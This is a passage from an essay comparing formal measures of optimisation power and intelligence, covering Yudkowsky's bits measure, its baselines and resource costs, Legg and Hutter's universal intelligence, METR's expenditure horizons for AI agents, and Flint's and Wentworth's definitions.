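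The reader who proposed the measure said this was the point of distinguishing optimisation power from power in general, and that disabilities should count only if they affect the signals leaving the brain. This is consistent, but it depends on drawing the boundary at the top of the spinal cord. If we randomised muscle movements instead, the person with the cut nerve would also score 1.2 bits, because random movements could light the arm lamp.

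The cut nerve still lowers the score from 4 bits to 2, because the person has one fewer lamp to get right. A commenter on *What is optimization power, formally?* mentions measuring a strategy's quality by its regret, the gap between its payoff and the best possible strategy's payoff. The person with the cut nerve has zero regret, since no signal from their brain could do better. But to calculate regret we need to know which strategies are possible, which again depends on whether we draw the boundary before or after the injury.

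### Doing nothing

Altair's motionless car suggests a third baseline, the null action, in which the system is present but does nothing. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* describes how to calculate this baseline. We replace the agent with a reference agent that always takes the null action, start the environment from the same range of situations, and work out how likely each outcome is at every later time, which gives a separate baseline for each moment. A garden looks much the same after a day without a gardener but may be overgrown after a summer, so the same neat garden can count as almost no optimisation after a day but many bits after a summer.

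A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposed measuring utility from the status quo, so that what a person already has earns no credit. Someone who turns $1,000 into $1,000,000 deserves a higher score than someone who starts with $1,000,000 and does nothing. This treats starting wealth as part of the environment. An author replied that the change would not work in the formula, which divided by how much the default was expected to exceed the worst outcome. Measuring from the default instead of the worst outcome would make the divisor zero. Another reference point would avoid this but could produce negative scores.

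In 2012, Altair wondered whether utility has a natural zero at the point where an optimiser has no resources, since it can't do anything without them. If utility were measured from that point, the idle millionaire's money would count in his favour. The two proposals therefore differ on whether to credit a system with its starting resources, even if they give it the same credit for everything it does.

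It can also be hard to identify the null action. For a parked car, doing nothing means staying parked. For a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour, it might mean letting go of the wheel and pedals, and the car would then probably leave the road. It might also mean holding the controls where they are, which would keep the car on the road only until the next bend. If doing nothing means coming to a safe stop, the baseline already includes a good deal of driving skill. An ordinary driver who stays on the road could look very capable compared with letting go of the controls, but unremarkable compared with coming to a safe stop.

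### The number-printing agent

A longer list of possibilities can raise a score on its own, as with the eight outcomes added below X0. Armstrong imagined an agent that has to print a whole number, zero or greater, and prefers smaller numbers, so it prints 0. If the printer can handle numbers of up to ten digits, there are 10^10 possibilities, and the agent scores about 33 bits when all of them are equally likely. With a twenty-digit printer, it scores about 66 bits, even though printing 0 is no harder.

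Armstrong credited the point to Tim Tyler, a reader who gave a similar example. Finding the smallest prime number between a million and a billion is essentially the same problem as finding the smallest prime between a million and a trillion, but the second counts as more bits of optimisation.

A more realistic baseline can remove some of this inflation. One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a huge number in which they break in different ways. If we count all of these equally, anything that prefers the laws to hold looks like a very powerful optimiser. The reader suggested weighting each outcome by its probability without the optimiser, or with something else in its place, which gives almost no weight to outcomes that break the laws of physics.

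Output randomisation doesn't solve the problem of the printer, because random signals would make a twenty-digit printer print long numbers. The extra digits are a feature of the equipment, so the agent again gets credit for them. If the printer had no limit on digits, the numbers couldn't all be equally likely, because equal probabilities over infinitely many numbers can't add up to one, so someone would have to decide which numbers a random printer favours.

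### Drawing the circle first

Some optimisers have a natural baseline. Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, distinguishes selection from control in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process tries many options from an explicit set, gets feedback on how good each one is and outputs one. A typical example is simulated annealing, a search algorithm that repeatedly tries candidate solutions. We can compare a selection process's output with a random element of the set, and Demski considers this comparison fairly objective.

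A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, takes only one path, so someone has to define the counterfactual paths. We could compare the missile with no missile at all, with a missile whose fins move at random, or with one whose fins stay still. A missile with still fins would hit a target straight ahead, so under that comparison the guidance system would get little credit for hitting it.

A program can also be both a selector and a controller. A chess program searches through many moves internally but plays only one game against its opponent. Demski says we can measure such a program as a selector, by how well it chooses within its model of the world, or as a controller, by how well it achieves its goals in the real world. A program with an excellent search and a bad model would score well as a selector and badly as a controller.

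In 2023, Demski argued that the need to define a baseline creates a deeper problem for Yudkowsky's measure. Yudkowsky had described a friend who drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can predict that they will arrive without knowing which turns the friend will take. To measure the friend's optimisation power, we might compare the actual drive with one in which the friend turns at random at every junction.

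Demski pointed out that Yudkowsky doesn't actually believe this would happen. Yudkowsky believes his friend is a capable driver, so he expects them to arrive on time whichever turns the friend takes. To get the baseline, he has to forget that his friend is capable while remembering everything else about the city. Demski suspected that any general procedure for doing this would need some way of detecting agents, because nobody can selectively forget an agent without first identifying it. He concluded that the measure can only serve as a check on agents we have already found.

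A commenter, who accepted that the circle is arbitrary, didn't find this so strange. When we admire a friend's competence, we can imagine what a typical person would have done in the same situation, and people seem able to make such comparisons meaningfully. Demski agreed, but doubted that a satisfying mathematical version could avoid already relying on something to detect the agent. The commenter's example shows that the measure is usable in everyday cases, where we already know who the friend is. It doesn't answer Demski's argument about finding an unknown optimiser, and methods that search data for agents have to get their boundaries in some other way.

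Demski's own alternative doesn't require imagining the world without the agent. Roughly, Alice regards Bob as optimising for a goal if, after learning his choice, she would make the same choice in pursuit of that goal. For example, if Bob has seen how a coin landed and Alice hasn't, she will adopt his belief about it. The baseline is what Alice believes before she learns Bob's choice. The test gives a yes or no instead of a number, but it can also rank people. If Alice would still follow Carol after learning what Bob chose, but wouldn't follow Bob after learning what Carol chose, she trusts Carol more.

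The commenter objected that children are clearly agents even though adults do everything better. Demski replied that children often surprise us in pursuit of their own goals, and that we can also judge them from the viewpoint of an observer with less knowledge or computing power. He was then asked whether the available actions matter too. An adult can pick up a toy more easily than a small child, but would probably do worse than the child if the adult had to choose every joint angle or the timing of every nerve impulse. So even if we don't imagine a world without the child, the result depends on where we assume the child's choices begin.

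### Baselines and beliefs

Garrett Baker, commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, objected to measuring optimisation with probabilities. It seemed to him that learning more about how an agent works would make its behaviour count as less optimised. If you wrote an optimisation algorithm and knew where it would end up, it would no longer count as an optimiser, and someone who knew everything would find no optimisers.

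One reply was that this misreads Yudkowsky's measure, which depends on how surprising the result would be if we believed there was no optimiser. Knowing that there is one makes the result unsurprising, but doesn't change the measure. MacDermott made a similar point with his robot. The 11 bits come from the difference between the actual room and the room without the robot, not from uncertainty about what the robot will do. Becoming more certain that the room would otherwise be untidy raises the score.

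Another commenter objected that there is only one way the world actually goes and that counterfactuals "live in the mind", so a measure built on them describes our beliefs as much as the system. The commenter saw a similar difficulty in physics. If the disorder of a substance reflects our uncertainty about it, we seem forced to say that ice cubes melt because we become more uncertain of their state.

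MacDermott replied that the score doesn't shrink to zero as we learn more about the actual world, because the baseline stays fixed. If the objection was that imagining a different world makes no sense, it would apply to every use of counterfactuals, and he wasn't convinced by it. Anyone who was convinced could still run the controlled experiment.

His reply defeats the claim that perfect knowledge would abolish optimisers, but without an experiment the number of bits still depends on someone's beliefs. Suppose one observer gives the room a 1/2048 chance of being tidy without the robot, while another, who knows that a neighbour sometimes drops in to clean, gives it a 1/4 chance. When the robot tidies the room, the first observer credits it with 11 bits and the second with 2. Repeated trials could show which observer is right about the neighbour. But they would first have to agree on whether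 to remove the whole robot, the robot and its charger, or only the program that controls it.

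## Charging for resources

Repeated trials could show how often a room would be tidy without the robot, but they wouldn't show whether the robot is clever or just well supplied. Hanson made this objection to *Measuring Optimization Power*, arguing that wealth and power can also produce unlikely results.

A raffle illustrates his worry. Suppose it has 1,048,576 tickets and one prize. A random ticket has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of winning, so winning is worth 20 bits. Someone rich enough to buy every ticket is certain to win and scores 20 bits without any skill.

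Yudkowsky replied that intelligence is narrower than optimisation power, and defined it as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" means working on many kinds of problem. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a person who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" is his answer to Hanson. The raffle winner has plenty of optimisation power but very little intelligence, because intelligence is that power divided by the resources used. Yudkowsky still thought the undivided score was right for measuring raw impact, and he accepted that when two equally intelligent sides compete, the one with more resources usually wins.

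Yudkowsky once heard a senior AI researcher suggest measuring an AI system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. He thought this treated the resources a system uses as if they were achievements. In his view, if two chess programs play equally well, the one running on the slower computer should be rated higher.

One reader objected that people don't use the word "intelligent" this way. The reader imagined an AI on a supercomputer that thinks at a third-grade level, and another on a phone that thinks at a second-grade level with a thousandth of the resources. The phone AI is much more efficient, but the reader expected us to call the supercomputer AI more intelligent. This is a fair point about ordinary language, but Yudkowsky could answer it by choosing another word. A flaw in the division itself would be a more serious problem for him.

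### Full marks for exhaustive search

Tim Tyler, who had pointed out the problem with prime numbers, also complained that the 2008 measure gives the highest score to a "brain-dead algorithm". He meant exhaustive search, which tests every candidate and so eventually finds the best one. Suppose a lock has 40 switches and opens for only one setting. A program that tries all of the roughly one trillion settings scores 40 bits for opening it, the same score as a locksmith who works out the setting at a glance.

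In the discussion thread *How to measure optimisation power*, a defender of the measure answered that it already accounts for resource use, because it scores only what a system achieves. A program with too little time or memory to finish its search achieves nothing and scores zero. The defender imagined an AI that people will smash in a year unless it produces something. If its exhaustive search takes longer than that, it scores zero.

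Tyler eventually agreed that his objection was largely ineffective, but he insisted that someone has to specify the limits. Otherwise, exhaustive search gets one score for ten minutes' work and another for ten years' work. Ten years is about 526,000 times as long as ten minutes, so a search that tests candidates in random order would gain about 19 bits from the extra time.

The thread's solution was to score the agent, its code, its hardware and its power together, but this doesn't answer Hanson. If we buy the program a faster computer, we have a new system with a higher score, and the score doesn't show how much of it came from the purchase.

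### Bits per trial

The simplest process on which to test Yudkowsky's division is random search, which draws candidates at random from the baseline distribution and keeps the best. After N draws, the best candidate will typically be in about the top 1/N of the distribution, so the search scores about log₂ N bits. (The exact average is about 0.8 bits higher for long searches with no ties, because of occasional lucky draws.)

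With 1,024 trials, random search scores about 10 bits, or 0.0098 bits per trial. With 1,048,576 trials, it scores about 20 bits, or 0.000019 bits per trial. The longer search uses the same procedure but looks 512 times less efficient.

The division also rewards stopping early, so a system built to maximise the ratio would make one guess and stop. A single random draw scores about 1.4 bits on average. Two draws average about 2.2 bits, or 1.1 per trial, and the ratio keeps falling with more draws.

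Dividing bits by resources can mislead because bits are a logarithmic measure, and each additional bit doubles the number of random trials needed. Yudkowsky gave an example in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, his follow-up to the exchange with Hanson. He imagined one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion arithmetic operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both achieve 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thought they might not be equally well designed, and that the mind with 80 bits was probably the better one.

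### Random trials as the unit

We can avoid the logarithm by stating how many random trials would match a result. A score of 10 bits corresponds to about 1,000 trials, and a score of 20 bits to about a million. We then divide that number by the number of trials the system used. For random search, the ratio is about one however long the search runs. If a better method finds a 20-bit result in only 100 trials, its ratio is about 10,000.

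This makes the difference between Yudkowsky's two minds much clearer. Suppose random search could test one guess per operation. A trillion guesses would give it about 40 bits, so the first mind does no better than random search. Two trillion guesses would give it about 41 bits, so the mind with 80 bits is 39 bits ahead, an advantage of about 550 billion to one. If each guess took a thousand operations to test, both minds would do better relative to random search, but the second mind's lead over it would still be 39 bits larger than the first's.

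A reader of Armstrong's 2012 post on Yudkowsky's measure proposed a statistical version. We imagine that a system generated N options at random and chose the best, and ask which values of N would make its actual choice likely. If the choice is better than all but 1 in 1,024 of the options, the most likely value of N is about 1,024. But a single choice is weak evidence, because the same result would be about half as likely if N were 256, and about a fifth as likely if N were 4,096. We would need to see many choices to estimate N with any precision.

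Natural selection looks powerful compared with random trials but weak compared with human engineers. Yudkowsky estimated that it has had 3.85 billion years and the chance to run about 10^44 experiments. That many random trials would yield only about 146 bits, enough to fix 73 bases of DNA. Selection has done far better because it builds on earlier successes. Yudkowsky still considered it very unintelligent, because he expected that engineers with as much time and as many experiments would produce vastly better designs.

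Counting random trials also does not measure how easy a problem is for other methods. In the discussion of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a reader compared two tasks that each involve writing ten million binary digits. The first is to make every digit the same as the one before it. Only two strings succeed, all ones and all zeros, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. The second is to write a file that plays as a pleasant song. Far more strings succeed, so success is worth fewer bits, even though writing a pleasant song is hard and the first task takes only a few lines of code.

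Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because we immediately see a short program that solves it. He said a mind that couldn't see the pattern, and could only submit strings to a tester that returned "good" or "bad", would find the repeated digits harder than the song. Another reader replied that if the tester gave partial credit, the digits would be much easier, since the mind could improve its string one digit at a time.

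A participant in *How to measure optimisation power* made a similar objection by comparing an arithmetic problem with a logic problem. In the first, a program has to find the number that gives a required total when added to a known number. In the second, it has to find true and false values that make a complicated logical formula true. We can choose the problems so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either one. A pocket calculator would then score as highly as a machine that could quickly solve any such logic problem, although nobody knows how to build that machine.

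For easy searches, Yudkowsky suggested asking how hard it is to find an algorithm that solves the problem. This explains why the repeated digits don't impress us, because the right program is short and easy to find. But the score then includes the effort of inventing the program, so we have to decide how to count that effort.

### One design and many games

Designing Deep Blue used resources once, while its search used them in every game. Yudkowsky pointed out that when people can see an obvious program for producing many solutions, all the solutions together impress them no more than writing the program does.

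Suppose that two chess programs win every game. The first took 1,000,000 units of resources to design and uses 100 units per game. The second took 10,000 units to design and uses 1,000 per game. After one game, the first has used 1,000,100 units in total and the second 11,000. After 10,000 games, the first has used an average of 200 units per game, including design, and the second 1,001. The totals are equal at 1,100 games, and after that the first program has used less. If we leave out design, the first uses less from the start. So even if we count the resources used in both design and play, we can't say which program is more efficient until we know how many games to include.

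Repeated use also causes problems for the undivided score. A reader of the 2008 post imagined a machine that takes a puzzle with eight equally likely states and always leaves it in the best one, which scores 3 bits. If we scramble the puzzle and run the machine again, it scores another 3 bits, for a total of 6. The total is correct in one sense, because the probability of solving the puzzle twice in a row by chance is 1 in 64, but it seems odd that the machine became twice as powerful because someone used it twice.

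The reader proposed separating the optimisation a system has exerted, which adds up over its uses, from its power, the score we should expect from a single use. Observed results only estimate this power. Suppose another machine leaves the puzzle in the best state twice and in a 1-bit state once. It averages about 2.3 bits, but it may have been unlucky. If it nearly always reaches the best state in the long run, its power is close to 3 bits.

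This works well for a puzzle solver, because we can easily tell one use from the next. It is less clear for a person. The reader found it natural that someone who plays more chess exerts more optimisation over a lifetime, but strange that running a copy of a brain through the same life a hundred times should make the brain a hundred times more powerful.

The number of trials also doesn't reflect how they were arranged. One computer that tests 1,024 candidates in a row takes 1,024 times as long as 1,024 computers that each test one at the same time, but both arrangements run 1,024 trials. The larger set of computers uses fewer resources if we count time, but more if we count equipment.

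### Prices and partial orderings

Hanson thought that simply dividing by resources made little sense. Economists describe a bakery with a production function, which gives the number of loaves for any combination of flour, ovens and labour. They can use it to work out how many loaves an extra oven would add. Hanson wanted to treat minds similarly, and he thought it would be hard to decide which inputs and features count as intelligence.

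Yudkowsky conceded in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that his division was "a very naive method". He pointed out that the economist's calculation also divides output by resources, but for the last unit added rather than the total. He also doubted that it would work for information, because two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, and there is no obvious way to count the resources used by someone who writes an essay from a thousand memories.

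Market prices would let us add memory, electricity and working hours together in dollars. Yudkowsky objected that this leaves the valuation to traders, who may be foolish. It also fails when we want to measure a whole economy, because the economy itself sets the prices. We also can't always infer prices from how a mind uses its resources. If it values a unit of memory at two units of processor time, memory may be worth that much to it, or it may be bad at using its processor. Physics sets the minimum energy that some operations require, but that doesn't determine how many hours of work a gigabyte of memory is worth.

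He was prepared to fall back on a partial ordering, in which only some pairs of systems are ranked. One system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources or fewer. If it does better with less time but more memory, neither ranks above the other. This avoids prices but leaves many pairs unranked.

Existing tests usually have rules about outside resources. One reader noted that IQ tests forbid mechanical aids and fix the time allowed, but can't remove the benefits of education. These restrictions are meant to hold outside resources equal. In computer Go contests, entrants supply their own hardware and get no extra credit for winning on an old machine, so the result measures the program and its computer together.

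Another reader raised a further problem with Yudkowsky's two minds. We know what one achieves with a trillion operations and what the other achieves with two trillion, but not how either would do with the other's number of operations. A mind might be unable to use a second trillion operations, or unable to work at all with only one trillion. The reader suggested that the measure should include the ability to use additional resources.

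### Intelligence across all environments

Legg and Hutter, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, took a different approach, which they developed further in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Informally, they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

The agent is π, a rule for choosing the next action from everything it has observed and done so far. Each environment μ is a computable process that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and Legg and Hutter cap this total at 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment with a ten-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and each additional bit halves the weight.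 Adding up the weighted rewards gives the agent's universal intelligence, Υ.

The formula provides a complete list of environments with a weight for each, which the planner with two possible rooms lacked. It also fixes the boundary between the agent and the environment in advance. The agent is everything that chooses actions, and the environment is everything that responds to them. If the available actions are "on" and "off", the two identical planners are the same π and have the same score, because their machines belong to different environments.

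The formula doesn't account for the resources used to choose an action. An agent that takes a second to choose gets the same score as one that takes a million years, as long as they choose the same actions. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical optimal agent, which no computer could run exactly. Ignoring resources is useful for theory because it sets an upper limit on intelligence that doesn't depend on the available hardware. But it leaves Tyler's complaint unanswered, because an agent can search as exhaustively as it likes between actions without lowering its score.

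The weights are also open to dispute. An agent that earned full reward in just one environment with a ten-bit description would outscore an agent that did so in a thousand environments with twenty-bit descriptions. Legg and Hutter justify the preference for simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle that we should favour the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. This seems reasonable if we want to know how an agent will do in the situations it will meet, because these needn't be the ones with the shortest descriptions.

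Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program for every environment. Tyler preferred Legg's AIQ, a practical approximation that tests agents on a sample of randomly generated environments.

José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a related test in 2010 that does take account of time. Their measure of an environment's complexity includes how long its program takes to run as well as the program's length, so the test can avoid environments that respond too slowly. The agent also has to act in real time. A slow agent gets through fewer rounds before the examiner stops the test, and has fewer chances to learn and earn rewards. Two agents that would choose identical actions can therefore get different scores. But a faster processor can also raise a program's score, so the test doesn't separate the program's performance from its computer's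 speed.

### Performance against spending

We can measure a system at many budgets instead of one and plot its performance against the resources it uses. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used this approach in July 2026. Tom Cunningham's survey of such measures for METR starts with a function s(x), the score a system achieves when it uses x dollars, hours or units of computation.

We can reduce a curve to one number in several ways. We can fix the budget and compare scores, or fix the score and compare the budgets needed to reach it. If the curve levels off, we can report its height there. If it keeps rising, we can report how much each doubling of the budget adds, which for random search is always one bit.

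Some real systems also gain slowly from very large numbers of attempts. METR quotes results for AlphaCode, a program that solves coding problems. It solved close to none of its test problems with one attempt at each, over 15 per cent with 1,000 retries and over 30 per cent with a million. Going from 1,000 retries to a million roughly doubled the success rate.

For pass-or-fail tasks, Erol and colleagues divide the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. An agent that charges $2 per attempt and succeeds one time in ten costs $20 per success on average. If each draw in a random search counts as one unit, the same calculation gives the average number of draws per success, which is 1,024 when one draw in 1,024 succeeds. Unlike bits per trial, this measure includes the cost of failed attempts without making a long search look worse than a short one.

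METR (2026) compared AI agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Each agent started from a version that trained in about 86 seconds and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. METR interviewed two contributors and estimated that people need about 16 hours of work to speed up training by another 1 per cent, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

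METR defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which it and a person would make equal progress. Below this budget, the agent makes more progress for the same money, and above it the person does. The measure works only if the agent's progress levels off at a lower level of spending than the person's. An agent that did better at every budget would have no expenditure horizon.

The measurements show why buying a second run need not double the gain, even when an agent does better than a person for $1,000. METR compares improvements to apples on a tree. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples quickly, leaving none within reach for a second run. The puzzle solver could double its total because someone gave it a freshly scrambled puzzle each time, but a training program stays faster once it has been sped up, so a second run can't make the same improvement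 again.

METR also had to account for luck. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries many versions will sometimes record a fast time by chance. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the improvement disappeared when METR timed their final programs again.

Even with everything in dollars, METR had to decide which costs to count. The agents' totals included model use and computing for experiments, and the experiments made up about 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. The human estimate covered only labour, although the two contributors had each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. METR left this spending out because it was modest, and one contributor said that ideas were the bottleneck.

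Knowledge was harder to charge for. Early in the contest, a 1 per cent improvement cost only about $200 of labour, largely because contributors were adapting techniques that other researchers had already developed. One contributor spent about 70 hours on his first record, mostly learning how the program and the contest worked, but only about ten minutes on his last. He also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Dividing those hours evenly among his 18 records would add almost 28 hours to each, including the last. Deep Blue's design cost raises the same problem, but here someone has tried to estimate the amount.

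### Curves that cross

A system that does better than another at every budget clearly ranks higher, but if their curves cross, the ranking depends on the budget. Suppose that one program tries a few well-chosen ideas and then runs out, while another searches slowly but never stops improving. With $100 to spend, the first achieves a 2 per cent improvement and the second 1 per cent. With $10,000, the first still achieves 2 per cent, but the second achieves 5 per cent.

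METR's two strongest agents seem to have crossed in this way. METR calculated their expenditure horizons under three assumptions about what it costs people to make a 1 per cent improvement. The figures in brackets show the improvement the agent had made by each horizon, found by multiplying out the horizon.

| Assumed human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 (0.12%) | $160 (0.16%) |
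| $2,500 | $3,300 (1.32%) | $2,300 (0.92%) |
| $10,000 | $14,400 (1.44%) | $9,400 (0.94%) |

GPT-5.5 has the longer horizon under the lowest-cost assumption, and Opus 4.8 does under the other two. At $160, GPT-5.5 had improved the program by 0.16 per cent and Opus 4.8 by less. At $3,300, Opus 4.8 had improved it by 1.32 per cent and GPT-5.5 by less than 1 per cent. Their curves must therefore have crossed between those budgets.

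METR describes the order of the models as "roughly preserved", and the early lead is small enough that it may be noise. The larger difference at high budgets is better evidence, though it comes from very few runs. The $14,400 figure is also above the $10,000 limit on each run, so it depends on how the curve would have continued past that limit. Even if this crossing is not real, the table shows that changing only the human cost estimate can reverse the order of two agents ranked by a single horizon.

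We can produce a single ranking by putting a monetary value on each improvement. METR describes this as choosing a utility function over score and spending, then letting each system spend the amount that maximises it. Suppose the two budgets in the invented example are the only options. If each 1 per cent is worth $1,000, the quick program gains $1,900 after costs, while the slow one gains $900 with the small budget and loses $5,000 with the large one. If each 1 per cent is worth $10,000, the quick program gains $19,900 and the slow one $40,000. The ranking therefore depends on how much the improvement is worth.

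The curves also depend on the boundary. A laboratory that rents its processors would charge an agent for its experiments, but one with idle processors might treat them as part of the environment and charge only for model use. If experiments account for 90 per cent of one agent's spending and 70 per cent of another's, leaving out experiments reduces $1,000 of spending to $100 for the first and $300 for the second. The first agent's curve moves further to the left, which can put it ahead at budgets where it used to be behind.

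## Scoring the whole system without singling out an agent

Whether idle processors should count against an agent's score depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. Several researchers have tried to avoid dividing a system into an optimiser and its surroundings by treating optimisation as something the whole physical system does. A laboratory would then get one score covering its agent, processors and power supply.

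### Returning to the target after a disturbance

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system without singling out an agent. Such a system tends to move into a small set of states from anywhere in a larger set, even if something disturbs it on the way. Flint calls the small set the target configuration set and the larger one the basin of attraction.

One of Flint's examples is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, beds, a power source, materials and a blueprint. If we leave the chamber alone, it will eventually contain a house that matches the blueprint. If we take down a wall overnight, the builders put it back up the next day. The basin includes every arrangement of the chamber that has able builders and usable materials in it. The targets are the far fewer arrangements that contain the finished house. If we scrambled the atoms thoroughly enough, no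 builders would be left and the chamber would no longer tend toward a finished house. Flint holds that every basin has a limit like this.

Another example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusts the guess in whichever direction reduces the error, until it settles near 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote an important variable while they were running, but this one recovers if we change its guess to 3. For the code Flint prints, the basin is smaller than he describes, because it doesn't include every number the computer can store. If we change the guess to −1, the program settles near −1.41421. If we change it to 100, each correction overshoots further than the last until the program fails.

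Billiard balls bouncing around a table are not an optimising system. They always come to rest, but if we move one of them while they are moving, they come to rest somewhere else. A satellite in orbit isn't one either, because after a push it stays in its new orbit.

Yudkowsky's measure depends on how improbable the result was, whereas Flint's definition depends on whether the system would still have reached it after a disturbance. Winning the million-ticket raffle with a single ticket is a 20-bit result. But if we had shaken the drum once more, someone else would almost certainly have won, so Flint would not call the ticket holder and the raffle an optimising system.

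### Robustness, duality and retargeting

Robustness is one of three respects in which Flint compares optimising systems. It is the number of ways we can disturb a system, and how much, without changing where it ends up. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom even if we push it, but a barrier on the slope will stop it. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, it can lift the ball over the barrier, so the system is more robust with the robot. The system is also fragile in new ways, since changing a single bit in the robot's memory might disable the robot. Flint gives no rule for weighing the new strengths against the new weaknesses.

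Duality is how far we can separate the part that does the optimising from the part it acts on. A robot moving a vase has high duality, while a tree has almost none. The tree grows towards its full size even if we cut off its branches, and it may sprout again if we cut through the trunk, but no single part of it controls this. Even its DNA can't be separated out as the optimiser, because DNA can do nothing without the rest of the cell, and the cell depends on the tree for water and energy.

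Flint's remaining quantity is retargetability, which is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target. A few changes to the robot's memory will make it put the vase somewhere else, but no such change will make a ball roll to a different place. We would have to alter the DNA in all of a tree's cells to make it grow leaves of another shape.

To apply these ideas to the identical planners with unequal machines, suppose each planner repeats its "on" command every minute. The room with the strong machine then recovers from a change to any of its twelve switches, while the other room recovers only from a change to the leftmost one. Both rooms are equally easy to retarget, because we need only change the planner's command to "off". Flint doesn't combine his quantities into one number, or say how much smaller than the basin the target set must be. If we used the fraction of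 switch settings that count as targets, it would be 1 in 4,096 for the strong room and 1 in 2 for the weak room. In bits, these are 12 and 1, the same scores we got from Yudkowsky's formula for the planner and machine together.

In a critical review published with Flint's essay, the reviewer notes that mathematicians already study such systems under the name of attractors, and that a system either reaches Flint's target set or doesn't, whereas improbability comes in degrees. The essay therefore mainly contributes a choice of what to study, a complete system including its sources of energy, rather than a new scale.

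### Bottle caps and livers

Flint was partly answering Daniel Filan, who argues in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* that we can't identify an optimiser by its effects alone. Filan argues against saying that a system optimises some quantity whenever the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. A water bottle's cap passes this test, because without it the water would evaporate or spill. If an open bottle would stay full for a year one time in 1,024, the cap scores 10 bits. But Filan thinks the cap is just a rigid object made by an optimiser that wanted the water to stay in.

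He didn't find this example entirely convincing, since one could exclude anything that is easier to describe as a rigid object than as an optimiser. His other example is his liver, which is too complicated to exclude in that way. By the same test, his liver counts as optimising his bank balance, because he would die and earn nothing if it stopped working, and it is hard to think of anything else it could do that would make him much richer.

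Flint can exclude the bottle cap. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a drop we take out doesn't go back in. He declines to say whether the liver is an optimiser. The person and the surrounding economy form an optimising system that can't work without the liver, but he doesn't expect there to be an answer about which part is doing the optimising. He compares this to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

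The answer about the cap is convincing, but the definition behind it also counts a ball rolling downhill as a weak optimising system. *Defining optimization*, an online guide to the problem, accepts that attractors in general count as optimising systems, and says that agents are the more interesting optimisers. It still lists the bottle cap as a difficult case and reports that researchers have no accepted formal definition of optimisation.

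Filan wanted a definition based on a system's internal workings, so that someone could read an algorithm and tell whether it optimises before running it. He worried that people might train a program to control something without realising that the program had itself become an optimiser. In a later review of his post, he wrote that he knew of no such definition. Flint's definition doesn't qualify, because it depends on what a system does when someone disturbs it.

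Filan argues in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* that the test of absence can also miss real optimisers. He adapts cases philosophers use to argue that people can be responsible for an act even if they could not have done otherwise. Suppose one robot tidies a room while another waits to take over if the first one fails. The room would be just as tidy without the first robot, so the test doesn't count that robot as an optimiser, even though it did the tidying. Flint's definition gives the right result for the room as a whole, which returns to being tidy whatever we disturb, but it doesn't identify which robot did the work.

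### Optimisation as compression

John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) describes optimisation as making the world easier to describe in a particular code. A good code uses short descriptions for common things. Morse code, for example, uses one symbol for "e" and four for "q". Suppose a code has short descriptions for finished houses and long ones for piles of timber. When builders turn the timber into a house, the description of the site gets shorter.

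Wentworth uses two probability models. M₁ gives the actual probabilities of the possible states of the world, X. M₂ gives the probabilities for which the code was designed, so a state to which M₂ assigns a probability of one eighth has a description of 3 bits. The average length of a description is:

average length = −Σ P(X | M₁) × log₂ P(X | M₂), summed over all states X

Optimising, in this sense, means changing M₁ so that the average gets shorter. The change could come from an agent choosing an action or from a physical system evolving over time. Wentworth told a reader that there need not be an optimiser at all.

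He then shows that this is the same as maximising expected utility. We can turn any utility function u over a finite set of states into a code by setting:

P(X | M₂) = 2^(αu(X)) / Z

α is any positive number, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking the negative logarithm gives a description length of log₂ Z − αu(X). Since Z is the same for every state, states with higher utility have shorter descriptions, and an action that raises expected utility shortens the average description in proportion.

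The average length is the entropy of the actual world, which measures how unpredictable it is, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the actual probabilities are from those in M₂. If nothing can reduce the entropy, maximising utility amounts to making the world resemble M₂ as closely as possible.

This gives a utility function a clear meaning, but it doesn't give a scale for optimisation power. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* finds that each "bit" in the formula is just a unit of utility. Suppose a room can be untidy, half tidy or tidy, with utilities of 0, 1 and 2. The table shows the description lengths when α is 1, before and after we double the utilities. Doubling them leaves every choice the same.

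| State of the room | Utility | Length in bits | Doubled utility | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untidy | 0 | 2.81 | 0 | 4.39 |
| Half tidy | 1 | 1.81 | 2 | 2.39 |
| Tidy | 2 | 0.81 | 4 | 0.39 |

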